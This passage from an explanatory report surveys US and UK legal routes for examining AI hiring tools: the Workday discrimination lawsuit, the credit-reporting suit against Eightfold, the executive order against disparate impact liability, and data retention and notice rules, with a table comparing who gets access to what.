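The court has so far ruled on who can sue and for what, but not on whether the software discriminates. In July 2024 it held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, if the allegations were true. That ruling matters for other vendors, which might have expected only their customers to be liable. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged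 40 or over join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications with its software during the period in question.

*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. The lawsuit now includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose a company based in California to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. Her refusal to dismiss the claims is not a finding against Workday,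 because a judge at this stage assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

The next stage, discovery, could reveal much more, because each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence. Mobley's lawyers could ask for applicants' scores and ages, the features each model used, the settings each employer chose and any bias tests that Workday ran. With those records, an expert could calculate selection rates for each position and rerun the same applications with a feature or filter removed.

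But much of the evidence may stay out of public view. Judges often let companies mark source code and business records as confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the results, as happened with iTutorGroup.

### Eightfold and credit-reporting law

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued Eightfold, a vendor of hiring software, in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which does not require them to prove discrimination. They claim that Eightfold collects information about applicants, scores them from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job, and passes the result to employers. They argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a company that runs background checks, and makes its evaluation a consumer report. Eightfold disputes the claims and says it uses information that applicants or its customers provide.

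If the court accepts their argument, employers would need an applicant's written permission to obtain such a report. Before rejecting someone because of it, an employer would have to give that person a copy and a description of their rights. The applicant could then dispute errors, such as a missing degree, and the agency would have to investigate. A company that wilfully breaks the law owes each affected person either their actual losses or $100 to $1,000, and possibly punitive damages, so a vendor with millions of applicants could owe a very large sum.

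Whether applicants would see their scores is less certain. The Act also gives people a right to see everything in their file except "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". Eightfold could argue that this exception covers a prediction of how well someone fits a job. The separate duty to provide a copy of the report before a rejection has no such exception, so it is more likely to give applicants access to their scores.

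One applicant's score would not reveal discrimination, but the applicant would learn that a score existed and which company produced it. People like Mobley have to work this out for themselves.

### US federal policy on disparate impact

Outcome audits in the United States get much of their legal weight from the doctrine of disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority and required a review of pending ones. In September 2025, the EEOC told staff to close its remaining disparate impact complaints.

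The order argues that disparate impact liability pushes employers towards the discrimination the law forbids. If a gap in outcomes creates a presumption of guilt, an employer can protect itself most easily by considering applicants' race and balancing its numbers. The order says this violates the Constitution's promise of equal treatment and stops employers from choosing people on merit. The concern has some basis in vendors' behavior, since pymetrics rejected models that failed the four-fifths rule.

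Defenders of the disparate impact doctrine, including states that have it in their own laws, can point out that a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that did not need them. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. Under the doctrine, an employer can defend a practice that has unequal results by showing that the job requires it. Without the doctrine, a filter that excludes many more women than men could be lawful even if it had nothing to do with the work, unless someone proved that the employer intended the result.

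Intent is especially hard to prove with hiring software, because the model has none and the vendor may not have known about the disparity. The order changes what federal agencies pursue, but applicants can still bring disparate impact claims, and states can enforce their own laws. An employer that stopped counting outcomes because of the order would gain little, since a court could later require it to hand over the applications and let the other side count them.

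### Records and notice in California, Illinois and the UK

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. An employer that tested for bias and fixed what it found is therefore in a better position than one that never tested. This partly offsets the fear that measuring a disparity only creates evidence against the employer.

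Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal. The state also forbids uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, and specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Applicants learn from the notice that a system may have assessed them, but they don't learn their scores or anyone's selection rates.

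In the UK, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which normally includes any score or ranking it gave them. The employer must usually reply within a month and cannot charge. Data protection law also requires an employer to assess the risks before using a system likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, though the employer does not have to publish the assessment. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

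### Who gets access, and for how long

| Route | Who gets access | What they get | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Anyone | Summary of rates and ratios by race and sex | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, once its hiring duties apply | Regulators and equality bodies | Documentation of data, design and tests | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Discrimination lawsuit, as against Workday | The applicants' lawyers and experts | Applications and scores, and possibly settings, models and internal tests | Damages and court orders |
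| Credit-reporting law, if it covers Eightfold | The individual applicant | A copy of the report, perhaps with the score | $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations |
| UK data protection law | The individual applicant | The applicant's own data | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |

A lawsuit is probably the only way for outsiders to get the individual records they need to calculate selection rates themselves and look for a cause, but it is also the slowest. The age claim against Workday covers applications from September 2020 onwards, and in June 2026 the parties were still arguing about which other claims could proceed. An employer that kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, would have deleted most of the evidence long before then. New York employers can take down an audit summary six months after they last use the tool. California's four-year retention period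 would preserve more, but it might still end before an applicant learns about the software.
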